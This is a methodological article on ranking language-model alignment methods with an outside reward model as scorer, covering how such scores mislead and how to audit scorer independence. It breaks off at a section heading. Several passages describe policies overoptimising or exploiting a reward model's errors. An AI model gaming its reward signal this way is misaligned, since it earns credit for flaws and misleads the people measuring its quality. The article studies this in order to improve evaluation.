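# Scoring alignment methods with another group's reward model: practice and validity

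## Why researchers score responses with another group's reward model

Developers first train a language model to continue text, and later train it to respond as people want, by answering questions, following instructions and declining dangerous requests. The techniques for this later stage are called alignment methods, and anyone who proposes a new one has to show that it beats the others. One common way is to compare the models that the methods produce, called policies. Each policy responds to the same prompts, a reward model (a model that gives a response to a prompt a single number) scores all the responses, and the method with the highest average score ranks first. The reward model used in the comparison, here called the scorer, is often one that another group trained and published, and that none of the compared methods used.

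### What a reward model learns

Reward models are trained on preference data. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), each item consists of a prompt, two responses written by a model, and a crowdworker's judgment of which is more helpful or, in a separate collection, more harmful. Meta gathered the data for *Llama 2* (2023) similarly. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two variants of the model, and rated how much better the chosen one was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons.

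To get a reward model out of this, the researchers took a chat model, removed the part that predicts the next word, and put in its place a part that outputs one number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. Training then minimises, over all the pairs,

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where y⁺ is the response the annotator chose, y⁻ is the one they rejected, and σ is the logistic function, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Behind the formula stands the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the probability of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use it to read score gaps as probabilities. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means that people should prefer the higher-scored response 73% of the time,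 and a gap of 2 means 88%. If the model puts the chosen response 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13. If it puts the rejected one 2 points ahead, the loss is 2.13, so training pushes hardest on the pairs that the model has wrong.

A reward model's training loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the loss, so a score of −2.4 has no meaning by itself. The differences are also noisy. On helpfulness pairs, Meta's helpfulness reward model picked the annotators' choice 80.7% of the time when they had marked it "significantly better" and 54.7% of the time when they had marked it "negligibly better". Random guessing would get 50%.

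### Why the training reward model cannot be the judge

Alignment methods optimise against a reward model in several ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains the policy on its own responses, favouring those that the reward model scores highly and penalising large drift from the starting model. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without needing a reward model, but one can still be used to choose the preferred response in each pair. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), for example, uses two public reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, to label the pairs for DPO.

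The reward model that a method uses in any of these ways is its training reward model, and a high score from it is weak evidence of quality. Each score can be treated as the response's real quality plus the reward model's error, so picking the highest-scoring of many responses selects for both. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the top response's lead over the average response is error. If a second reward model's errors are unrelated to the first's, its scores will on average reflect only the half that is real. The whole case for using another group's reward model depends on the two models' errors being unrelated.

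Researchers could ask people to judge the responses instead, but Bai and colleagues call this slow and expensive. The human evaluation in *Llama 2* used about 4,000 prompts with three raters for each comparison, and researchers don't repeat work on that scale for every setting of every method. Even then, the raters' agreement was between 0.37 and 0.55 on a statistic whose maximum is 1. Agreement was lowest when the two models were close, which is when researchers most need an answer.

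An LLM judge is a general language model, such as GPT-4, that a researcher prompts to choose the better of two responses. It costs less than human judges but still costs a significant amount. It also has biases, such as favouring one position in the prompt. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, therefore gave GPT-4 each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Comparing six methods this way on 1,000 prompts takes 30,000 judgements, because there are 15 pairs of methods and each is judged in both orders. A reward model scores each response separately, so the same comparison takes 6,000 scorings.

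Scoring responses with another group's reward model now takes very little compute. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters averages 70.9 across seven reward-model benchmarks, compared with 70.5 for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model from 2024. The smaller model runs on an ordinary graphics card. Its weights are public and fixed, so other researchers can rescore the same responses years later and get the same numbers. They can't count on this with a commercial judge, because its owner may update or withdraw it. The reward model also looks neutral because another group trained it for its own purposes.

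### From an overfitting test to a referee

Laboratories first scored responses with a second reward model to check their own training. Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, split their preference data into two halves and trained a separate reward model (which they call a "preference model") on each. They used the "train" model to supply the reward for reinforcement learning and the "test" model only for evaluation. They repeated this at seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs they trained every policy against the 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in the other they trained each policy against a reward model of its own size.

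In all cases, the two scores agreed closely early in training and later diverged, with the test model giving the lower score. In the paper's main example, this happened after about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones, and policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the largest test model. The test model therefore detected overoptimisation, in which a rise in a reward model's score no longer brings a rise in what the score was meant to measure.

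The researchers caution that their experiments "are not conclusive" because both reward models may fail in correlated ways, a caveat that matters more for later uses of the idea than for their own. Both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers, who followed the same instructions and mostly compared responses from the same 52-billion-parameter models. The split can expose a policy that has exploited quirks of one half of the data, but not a taste that all the crowdworkers share, such as one for confident wording, because both reward models will have learned it. When the same team later showed crowdworkers snapshots of its policies, the policies did improve, but by less than the reward models had predicted.

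To save money and time, Meta's researchers used their own reward models' scores to choose among candidate models over five rounds of training, and used human evaluators only for major versions. They knew that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target, so they checked the scores in two ways. Three annotators rated a set of responses on a seven-point scale, and the scores followed their ratings well. The team also ran a second, more general reward model, trained on a range of open-source preference datasets, to see whether its scores would diverge from the first's. They had not seen this happen, and guessed that regularly retraining the reward models on new data was helping.

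This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but Meta's own helpfulness model had also been trained partly on open-source preference datasets, so the two reward models may have shared some data, which would make them less likely to disagree. When comparing Llama 2 with ChatGPT, the researchers noted that their own reward model might favour Llama 2, so they had GPT-4 judge as well. Llama 2's win rate (the share of prompts on which its response was judged better) was lower with GPT-4 as the judge, as they had expected, but stayed above 60%.

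Song and colleagues used a second reward model to compare alignment methods. Their method, PRO, trains a policy on lists of responses ranked by one reward model, RM_train. For the evaluation they used a different one, RM_eval, "to avoid unfairness". Both were open-source checkpoints. The average RM_eval score is the main column in a table that compares PRO with five other methods, including PPO-style training and DPO. PRO came first in two of three training settings. Anthropic had wanted to know when to stop trusting a training run, which only requires a second model that can reveal a divergence. Ranking competing methods correctly is harder and may depend on small differences in score.

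### The practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use outside scorers routinely and rather loosely. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) proposes AISP, a method that steers a language model without changing its weights. AISP adds random noise to the model's internal state just before the choice of each word, scores the finished responses with a reward model, shifts the noise towards whatever scored well, and repeats. After 32 rounds of 32 responses, it keeps the best one. The paper mainly compares it with plain best-of-n sampling, using the same total of 1,024 responses. UltraRM guides the search in half of the experiments and Eurus in the other half. According to the description of the metrics, UltraRM gives the final score in both. If so, half of the results are scored by the same reward model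 that the methods optimised, rather than by an outside one.

The table shows AISP's lead over best-of-n in average score, calculated from the paper's results on two prompt sets, SHP and HH-RLHF.

| Prompts and base model | Lead when UltraRM guides | Lead when Eurus guides |
|---|---|---|
| SHP, Llama-3-8B | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| SHP, Vicuna-7B | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| SHP, Gemma3-4B | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-3-8B | 0.17 | 0.06 |
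| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| HH-RLHF, Gemma3-4B | 0.42 | 0.02 |

AISP stays ahead of best-of-n in all six rows, but its lead is smaller under Eurus in every row, averaging 0.20 compared with 0.53 under UltraRM. In the fourth row, a variant of best-of-n overtakes AISP under Eurus. Part of the larger lead may therefore come from AISP being better at optimising for UltraRM in particular. Eurus may also be a poorer guide for both methods, and the design cannot separate the two explanations. The advantage of access to the scorer is clearer. With Llama-3-8B on SHP, best-of-n scores −2.38 when UltraRM picks the winner and −6.42 when Eurus does, a gap about four times the largest lead in the table. A comparison that let only one method optimise the scorer would mostly measure that advantage.

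Other groups use several scorers, or pair one with a different kind of judge. Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, use three large language models as judges in one evaluation and three public reward models in another. They picked the reward models for their rank on RewardBench, a public leaderboard, and for the diversity of their base models. Reward models with different base models can still share training data. One of the three is INF-ORM and another is a Skywork model, and INF-ORM's training pairs derive from a Skywork dataset, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). In *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026), the main results are still scores from the reward model that guided generation, and a separate 72-billion-parameter judge is used to detect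 overoptimisation. This is closer to Anthropic's use in 2022 than to PRO's.

### Standing in for people, or true by declaration

The statement "method A obtains a higher reward than method B" can mean two different things. In most of the work above, the reward model's scores are predictions of what people would prefer, and those predictions can be wrong. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) uses public reward models this way, as a substitute for human views on helpfulness and honesty. The study leaves out six language models because they had contributed to the datasets behind those reward models. This precaution makes sense only if a reward model can wrongly favour some language models.

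In a synthetic experiment, the researcher instead stipulates that a particular reward model represents what an imaginary user wants. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give a small example in which a model answers a political prompt with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these at 1 and 2. Optimising the user's true values, with a moderate penalty for drifting from the original model, raises the neutral share only to 23%, for an average value of 1.23. Optimising an exaggerated reward of 0 and 3 raises the share to 69% and the average, still measured by the user's true values, to 1.69. The user's preference for neutral answers is not in doubt because the example stipulates it. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Gao and colleagues (2022) use a "gold" reward model in place of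 human annotators.

Treating a reward model as the truth by declaration is a sound way to study optimisation, because researchers can then measure the error in the training signal exactly. However, it supports no conclusions about people, and papers can easily confuse the two readings. Wang and colleagues introduce the user's reward model as a learned "proxy" for what the user wants, then treat it as the user's true utility. They also have GPT-4 compare the responses, which provides at least one result that does not depend on the declaration.

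### What has to be true

Where the scorer stands in for people, a ranking of methods by its scores rests on four assumptions.

1. The scorer tracks human preference on the responses that it actually grades. High marks on someone else's test set do not settle this. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, two public reward models of the time agreed with the annotators in 52.8% and 53.8% of pairs, barely better than chance, while GPT-4 managed 58.6% and Meta's own model 63.2%. Well-aligned policies make the job harder still: Bai and colleagues saw a reward model's accuracy fall from 74% on responses from their early models to 67% on those from their best ones.

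2. The scorer's errors are independent of the training signal. If the scorer and a method's training reward model make the same mistakes on the same responses, the method gets credit for mistakes it has learned to exploit. A different name on the model does not rule this out, as INF-ORM and Skywork show. UltraRM and Eurus are another such pair, since both owe part of their training to a dataset called UltraFeedback.

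3. The scorer's errors fall equally on all the methods. A scorer that overrates every response by the same amount changes no ranking. One that overrates long responses does, as soon as one method writes at greater length than the rest, and it does so even if no method ever trained on a reward model.

4. Differences between scores mean something. On the Bradley–Terry reading, a lead of 0.25 on a single pair says that people would choose the leader 56% of the time, but only if the scorer's probabilities are right, and Bai and colleagues found theirs less reliable at high scores. Nor do two reward models share a unit. When Kanai and colleagues tuned the setting by which AISP divides the reward, they searched between 0.1 and 0.7 for UltraRM and between 60 and 480 for Eurus.

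## Choosing a scorer and checking that it is independent

When two reward models make the same mistakes, there is usually a traceable reason. They learned from the same preferences or the same people, or they started as the same language model. Researchers can look for these reasons before they score a single response, by asking five questions about the scorer:

- Does it share preference data with any of the compared methods?
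- Does it share a labeller, whether a group of people or GPT-4?
- Does it share a base model, the language model that its training started from?
- Does it share a developer?
- Did it help to produce any of the policies, by labelling or filtering training data or by choosing which checkpoint (saved version) of a policy to keep?

Researchers need to ask these questions about every method in the comparison and its training reward model. If the scorer is linked to only one method, it biases the ranking towards that method. Links to all of them do less harm, but the bias doesn't cancel out, because the method that optimises its training signal hardest tends to pick up the most errors from that signal.

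### Shared data and shared labellers

Every preference dataset contains wrong labels and odd preferences, and any model trained on it learns some of them. *UMM-RM* (2025) proposes a reward model that is harder for a policy to exploit, and tests it on four language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. To judge the resulting policies, the researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on the same preference data and used its scores as "a proxy for human judgments". This model can catch mistakes that the smaller ones make because of their size, but it can't be relied on to catch errors in the shared labels. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 nano compare the responses, as a check from outside the dataset.

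*RLHF in an SFT Way* (2025) uses a scorer that shares both data and a developer with the training set. The policies train on OffsetBias, a preference dataset built to counter six common biases, and are scored by OffsetBiasRM, a reward model from the same developers. The test prompts come from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The researchers chose OffsetBias because, with HH-RLHF and its own reward models, the response that people had chosen often scored lower than the one they had rejected. That is a sensible reason to use cleaner data, but it doesn't make the scorer independent. Since all the aligned models in the results share this training set, the link favours whichever method fits the OffsetBias preferences most closely, and that may not be the one people would like best.

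Two datasets with no prompts in common can still reflect the same preferences if the same labeller produced both. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, made a cleaned version of HH-RLHF by asking GPT-4 four times which response in each pair was better. They kept the pairs on which it gave the same answer at least three times, regardless of what Anthropic's crowdworkers had chosen. A reward model's accuracy on the cleaned data is therefore its rate of agreement with GPT-4, and a scorer trained on GPT-4's choices has an advantage there that it wouldn't have on human labels. If a compared method also trained on GPT-4's labels, and GPT-4 is then used to confirm the scorer's ranking, the method, the scorer and the check all depend on GPT-4's preferences, so their agreement is not independent evidence. An audit should record who labelled each dataset as well as its name.

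### Shared base models

The most detailed evidence on base models comes from Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They tested ten leading reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each model scored one-word answers to 54 prompts. Half of the prompts were variants of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asked for the worst thing. The answers came from word lists that psychologists had already sorted by the values the words express. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friendship", concern relationships with others.

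The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). They also appeared at the top of the rankings, the part that matters most when a policy optimises the score. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those for a Llama-based model included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. On a second set of word lists, the Llama-based models favoured authority and fairness, and the Gemma-based models favoured care, loyalty and sanctity.

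Public reward models differ in more than their base model, so the researchers also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed constant. They repeated the experiment with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a separate collection. The source of the data made little difference, but mitigating the gap took about 100,000 pairs or more.

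Even the largest amount of data did not close the gap between a reward model that started from Qwen2.5 3B and the other two. The Qwen model leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did. The researchers also examined two reward models from another group, called GRMs, one based on Llama and one on Gemma. These still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. This result may not carry over to ordinary reward models, because the GRM training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text and may also preserve its leanings.

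The leaning was there before anyone trained a reward model. To show this, the researchers treated the difference between two language models as a reward model in its own right. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it probability q, the word's score is

½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

The first factor keeps words that neither model would produce from dominating the list. The second is positive when Llama is more likely than Gemma to produce the word. Across all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and the gap was generally larger for larger models.

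A scorer and a training reward model with the same base therefore start with the same leanings, and a typical public dataset may not be large enough to remove them. A scorer with a different base makes less similar errors, but it still has the leanings of its own base. It is less certain how much these leanings affect a comparison of methods. The experiments mostly used single words, although the researchers cite earlier work in which slightly longer responses showed similar patterns. A preference for "freedom" over "love" could affect the scores of advice on whether to leave a job, but it should hardly affect the scores of instructions for descaling a kettle.

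The scorer can also share a base model with the policies. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that reward models rank responses from their own base-model lineage slightly higher on average. In its own tests of five reward models, scores also rose or fell with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. A simple correction that worked for length did not remove this effect. If all the policies in a comparison start from the same base, they share most of the advantage. But if one starts from Llama and another from Qwen, a Llama-based scorer may favour the first for reasons unrelated to the alignment method.

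### Shared developers, and scorers that helped with training

Two reward models from the same developer may be linked in other ways. Developers reuse datasets, labeller instructions and filters, and they don't always document this. For instance, the Skywork-Reward-V2 models share one training pipeline but have different base models, which is why Fein and colleagues used three of them to see how biases vary with the base. Training with one of these models and scoring with another would change little besides the base model.

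The most damaging link between a scorer and a policy is when the scorer has already helped to train that policy. This can happen even if the method never optimises the scorer's output. *CLHA* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) runs a public reward model over the preference data before training. If two responses have very similar scores, the method doesn't push the policy to separate them. If the response that people chose scores below zero, the policy doesn't learn to imitate it. In one example, a user asks how to make an omelette and the chosen response only asks what kind the user wants. The reward model gives it −0.081, so it is left out of the imitation step. This filtering may well improve the data. But if the same reward model then scored the finished policies, its scores would favour the method whose training data it had selected over rivals trained on all the data.

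Choosing checkpoints with the scorer has a similar effect, though researchers seldom count it as training. Suppose a method produces ten checkpoints of equal quality, and the scorer's average for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest-scoring checkpoint will on average score 0.15 above its true value. A rival method with only one checkpoint gets no such advantage. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting scores on another removes the error that comes from the particular prompts, but not the scorer's bias toward one checkpoint's style, which only a different scorer or human judges could reveal.

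The same scorer can validly label the training data and evaluate the trained policies if the experiment defines its scores as the ground truth. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a Skywork reward model for all the preference data and evaluation scores for its smaller policies. For the larger ones, it uses GPT-4.1 Nano instead, because the "gold" model must be stronger than the reward model being trained.

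### The audit applied to OpenAssistant's reward model

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared several alignment methods on HH-RLHF, using policies that started from Llama 2 7B. They scored the responses with oasst-rm-2-pythia-6.9b, a reward model from the open-source chatbot project OpenAssistant. They state that this model was "not involved during training". The average scores were 0.523 for RRHF (a method that trains on ranked responses), 0.529 for PRO, 0.611 for DPO, 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.718 for PPO. In iterative DPO, the policy writes new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO training repeats.

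The scorer's model card, OpenAssistant's *Pythia 6.9B Based Reward Model*, lists six sources of training data: OpenAssistant's own conversations in four languages; SHP, a set of preferences between forum replies; WebGPT, which compares answers to factual questions; half of HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion; a tenth of a set of summary pairs; and a tenth of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. The HH-RLHF portion is about 16,000 of roughly 160,000 training pairs. The scorer played no part in training the policies, but it was trained on some of the same data. The card doesn't identify which HH-RLHF pairs were used, so other researchers can't use it to exclude them.

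Anthropic's crowdworkers labelled the HH-RLHF portion of the scorer's training data, and their choices also define what the compared methods were learning. Removing the 16,000 pairs that the scorer saw would not break this link, because the same crowdworkers labelled the remaining pairs. The other five sources reduce the crowdworkers' influence on the scorer but do not remove it.

*Base model.* The scorer started from a version of Pythia 6.9B and the policies from Llama 2 7B, so there is no direct link.

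*Developer.* OpenAssistant had no part in developing the compared policies, and Anthropic collected HH-RLHF but didn't train the scorer. The scorer and the policies are connected only through the data.

The scorer supplied no labels or rewards for training the policies. However, Xu and colleagues used its scores to show that three additions to PPO helped, raising the average from 0.706 to 0.718, and then compared the improved version with DPO. The same additions also helped on programming tasks, where tests check the answers, so the choice to include them may not have depended on the scorer. Even if the whole 0.012 gain came from tuning PPO to the scorer, it would be smaller than PPO's lead of 0.040 over iterative DPO and 0.107 over plain DPO.

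Shared data is therefore the main concern. All five methods trained for the HH-RLHF task, so the shared data doesn't favour any of them outright. But PPO and iterative DPO optimise a learned reward model on fresh responses, which gives them more opportunity to exaggerate whatever the crowdworkers liked. If the scorer has learned the same preferences, it will count some of that exaggeration as improvement. The researchers also had GPT-4 compare PPO with plain DPO, and PPO won 42% of the comparisons and lost 30%. GPT-4 didn't label HH-RLHF, so PPO's lead over DPO is unlikely to come only from the shared data. The scorer can reasonably be called "unused in training", but it isn't independent of the training data, and a paper that uses it should state both facts.

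### Today's open scorers

The table describes six families of open reward models that a researcher might now consider. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* and the studies by Christian and Fein and their colleagues report the families' base models.

| Scorer and developer | Base models | Preference data | Links to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Skywork) | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 0.6B and others | 26 million pairs selected from 40 million, with labels from people and language models | All versions share one training pipeline |
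| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (Skywork) | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 27B | About 77,000 pairs | INF-ORM and the GRMs use Skywork data |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (Allen AI) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Pairs curated to avoid a preference for long responses | The same group publishes the RewardBench 2 leaderboard |
| ArmoRM (RLHFlow) | Llama 3 8B | Ratings from several datasets, including UltraFeedback | UltraRM and Eurus also learned from UltraFeedback |
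| INF-ORM (INF Tech) | Llama 3.1 70B | Pairs derived from a Skywork dataset | Skywork |
| GRM (Ray2333) | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B | A mixture of 632,000 open-source pairs, then Skywork data | Skywork |

Every family in the table has a Llama-based version, and for three of them Llama is the only base. Three of the six, each from a different developer, were trained on Skywork's earlier preference data. A researcher who picked Skywork-Reward v0.2, INF-ORM and a Llama-based GRM as independent scorers would therefore have three models that share a base-model family and a dataset. InternLM2-7B-Reward and Eurus-RM-7B are outside the Llama family, since they start from InternLM2 and Mistral, though Eurus's training data includes UltraFeedback.

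The more popular a scorer is, the more likely it is that one of the compared methods has already used it, because people download reward models for training as well as evaluation. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports that the Llama version of Skywork-Reward v0.2 and ArmoRM were the two most downloaded of its dedicated reward models in July 2026. Neither a Skywork model nor ArmoRM could independently score the policies in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, for example, because that study used both to label its training pairs.

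### The most accurate scorer or the least related one

Researchers who choose the least related scorer may have to give up some accuracy. A reward model that has learned from HH-RLHF will often score responses to HH-RLHF prompts more accurately than one that hasn't, and the strongest public reward models tend to draw on the same few datasets and base models.

A small calculation shows when that is worth doing. Suppose, as before, that the training reward model's errors are normally distributed and as large as the real differences in quality, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a method picks responses that this reward model scores 2 points above average, then on average 1 point of the lead is real. The scorers' errors are normally distributed too. Two scorers are available:

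- The accurate scorer has errors with a standard deviation of 0.8, and it picks the better of two random responses 79% of the time. Its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the training reward model. It will report a lead of 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4 points.
- The unrelated scorer has errors with a standard deviation of 1.5, and it picks the better response only 69% of the time. Its errors have no correlation with the training reward model's. It will report a lead of 1 point.

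In the same example, a rival method uses no reward model and improves real quality by 1.2 points. The accurate scorer wrongly ranks it second, while the unrelated scorer ranks it first. With 1,000 prompts, the unrelated scorer's errors add a standard error of only about 0.07 to the difference between the two methods. More prompts would reduce that error, but not the 0.4 points of false credit from the accurate scorer.

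A comparison of methods averages over many prompts, so the scorer's random errors mostly cancel out, but errors it shares with one of the methods do not. A weaker but less related scorer is therefore the better choice more often than a leaderboard would suggest. This only holds if the weaker scorer's errors are random with respect to the methods. If it is weak because it rewards length, its errors will go in the same direction on every prompt and won't average out.

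An independent scorer is useful only if it is also accurate enough. Liu and colleagues complain that researchers usually pick reward models by intuition and don't verify them. One public model in their tests agreed with the labels on only 25% of helpfulness pairs, far worse than guessing. The most accurate scorer also depends on the purpose. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Eurus had the lowest benchmark score of the five models studied in depth but was the best of them at preferring actions that follow social norms. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that even different post-trained versions within one model family produce reward models with different abilities. Researchers therefore have to test a candidate on prompts like their own.

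Researchers should first exclude any scorer that was used to label, filter or select anything for a compared method. They should then test the remaining scorers on a human-labelled sample of their own prompts, drop those that do badly, and choose the one least related to the compared methods, even if a more closely related one is a few points more accurate. If some link remains, as it did with OpenAssistant's model, they should name it in the paper and say which method it would favour.

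## Scoring the responses and turning scores into a comparison

A mistake at any step after choosing the scorer can change the ranking, and readers can't detect it from the final average.

### Prompts

No method should have trained on the test prompts, and no researcher should have used them for tuning. Otherwise a policy can score well by repeating what it saw in training, or because someone picked settings that happened to suit those prompts. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, an NVIDIA comparison of alignment methods, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) choose settings and checkpoints on 1,024 prompts from LMSYS-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. They report results on another 1,024 prompts from that collection and on 805 from the AlpacaEval benchmark. The AlpacaEval results show whether the gains carry over to a different kind of prompt.

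### Decoding settings

A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, compares summaries generated at different temperatures, with GPT-4 as the judge. At temperature 0, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. At high temperatures, PPO's performance could fall to the level of the base model, while DPO's declined much less.

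Sampling temperature can matter more than the alignment method. People preferred a PPO policy's summaries at temperature 1 to the same policy's summaries at temperature 0 only 17% of the time. They preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time when each policy ran at a temperature that suited it.

Researchers should give every method the same settings, or tune each method's temperature on separate prompts and say so. They shouldn't lower the temperature just to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour under test and can add noise (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). In one of Miller's examples, moving to temperature 0 triples the part of the variance that extra samples can't remove.

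The length limit should also be generous and the same for all policies. Song and colleagues allowed at most 128 new tokens, or roughly a hundred English words. A limit that tight cuts off a wordy policy more often than a terse one, and the reward model then scores unfinished text.

### The scorer's template

A reward model takes the prompt and response as one sequence of tokens, formatted with a chat template whose special markers show who is speaking and where each turn ends. In OpenAssistant's template, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) follows, each turn opens with a marker for the user or the assistant and closes with an end-of-text marker. If a researcher uses the policy's template instead of the scorer's, or joins the prompt and response as plain text, the scorer will still return a number without an error message.

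*Poolwise* (2026) measures the damage by how far a response's score drops when a random prompt replaces its own. For one Skywork-Reward-V2 model, the drop is 3.16 points with the full template. Removing the start marker makes no difference, but removing the end marker shrinks the drop to 0.51, so the score hardly depends on whether the response answers the question. Before the full run, researchers can do the same test on fifty responses by swapping their prompts and confirming that the scores fall.

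The wording around a response also affects the results. On one test in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, five reward models scored between 0.417 and 0.585 with the researchers' own wording and between 0.693 and 0.787 with a different wording.

### Cut-off responses

The end marker matters because the score comes from that position. A reward model computes a number at every token, but its training loss uses only the last one. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) lists these numbers for a summary ending in "leave me alone?". They are −3.93 at "me", −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end marker. Only the 0.65 is the response's score. The researchers found that the numbers at other positions were almost always negative for every policy and reward model they tried.

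A response that hits the length limit has no end marker, so a script that reads the score at the last token will record a meaningless, usually low number. This will lower scores most for the method with the longest responses.

Padding can cause a similar error. To score many responses at once, software pads the shorter ones with a special token. The script then finds the end of each response by locating the first padding token and going back one. If the same token serves as both padding and end marker, the script stops one token too early and, in the example above, returns 0.24 instead of 0.65. Huang and colleagues advise against sharing the token because a policy trained that way may not learn to stop, so more of its responses run into the limit.

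*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives responses cut off by the length limit a large negative reward, such as −10, during PPO training to teach the policy to finish. In an evaluation, however, the choice of penalty could decide the ranking. Suppose the limit cuts off 5% of method A's responses and 1% of method B's, and complete responses average about 0. A penalty of −10 then lowers A's average score by 0.4 points more than B's, which is more than many of the leads papers report. It is safer to raise the limit until almost no response reaches it, and to report the share that still does for each method.

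The scorer has an input limit as well, and a long prompt can push the end of the response past it. Huang and colleagues shortened overlong forum posts by removing the last paragraph rather than cutting the text at a fixed token. Researchers should shorten the prompt, not the response, and use the same rule for every method.

### Why a score means nothing by itself

Even when every score is valid, a 3 on one prompt and a −2 on another don't show that the first response is better. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the training loss unchanged, and the amount can even differ from prompt to prompt. Take a reward model r and make a second one by adding c(x) to its scores on each prompt x:

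r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For any two responses to the same prompt, the added amount cancels:

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = r(x, y⁺) + c(x) − r(x, y⁻) − c(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

Both models have the same loss on every pair and predict the same preferences, so no amount of preference data can show which is right. Rafailov and colleagues call two such reward functions equivalent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

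A trained reward model's offset c(x) is a by-product of its training. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) combines several reward models, and taking the median or minimum of their scores makes no sense if each model has its own offsets. It therefore adds a small penalty on (r⁺ + r⁻)² during training, which pulls the two scores in each training pair towards opposite sides of zero. This determines the offset but doesn't make scores comparable between prompts, because a pair of excellent responses and a pair of terrible ones both end up centred on zero. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses don't have a free offset, because each rating gives the score a target value.

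A large part of the variation in scores comes from the prompt. *Poolwise* attributes 0.45 to 0.60 of the variation in reward to differences between prompts for three Skywork models. Some of this may reflect real differences in response quality, because some prompts are easier to answer well, but these can't be separated from the offset using the scores alone.

Two raw means can be compared safely if both methods responded to the same prompts, because each c(x) enters both means equally. The comparison is no longer safe if one method is missing a score for a prompt. Suppose A and B respond equally well to 100 prompts and both average 0, but both responses to one prompt score −10 because of that prompt's offset. If the script fails on B's response and the researcher drops only that score, B's mean rises to 0.10 and B appears to win. The researcher should drop the prompt for both methods. A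 fixed penalty for cut-off responses causes the same problem, because it doesn't shift with c(x) as the other method's score does.

### Why sigmoid means can reverse a ranking

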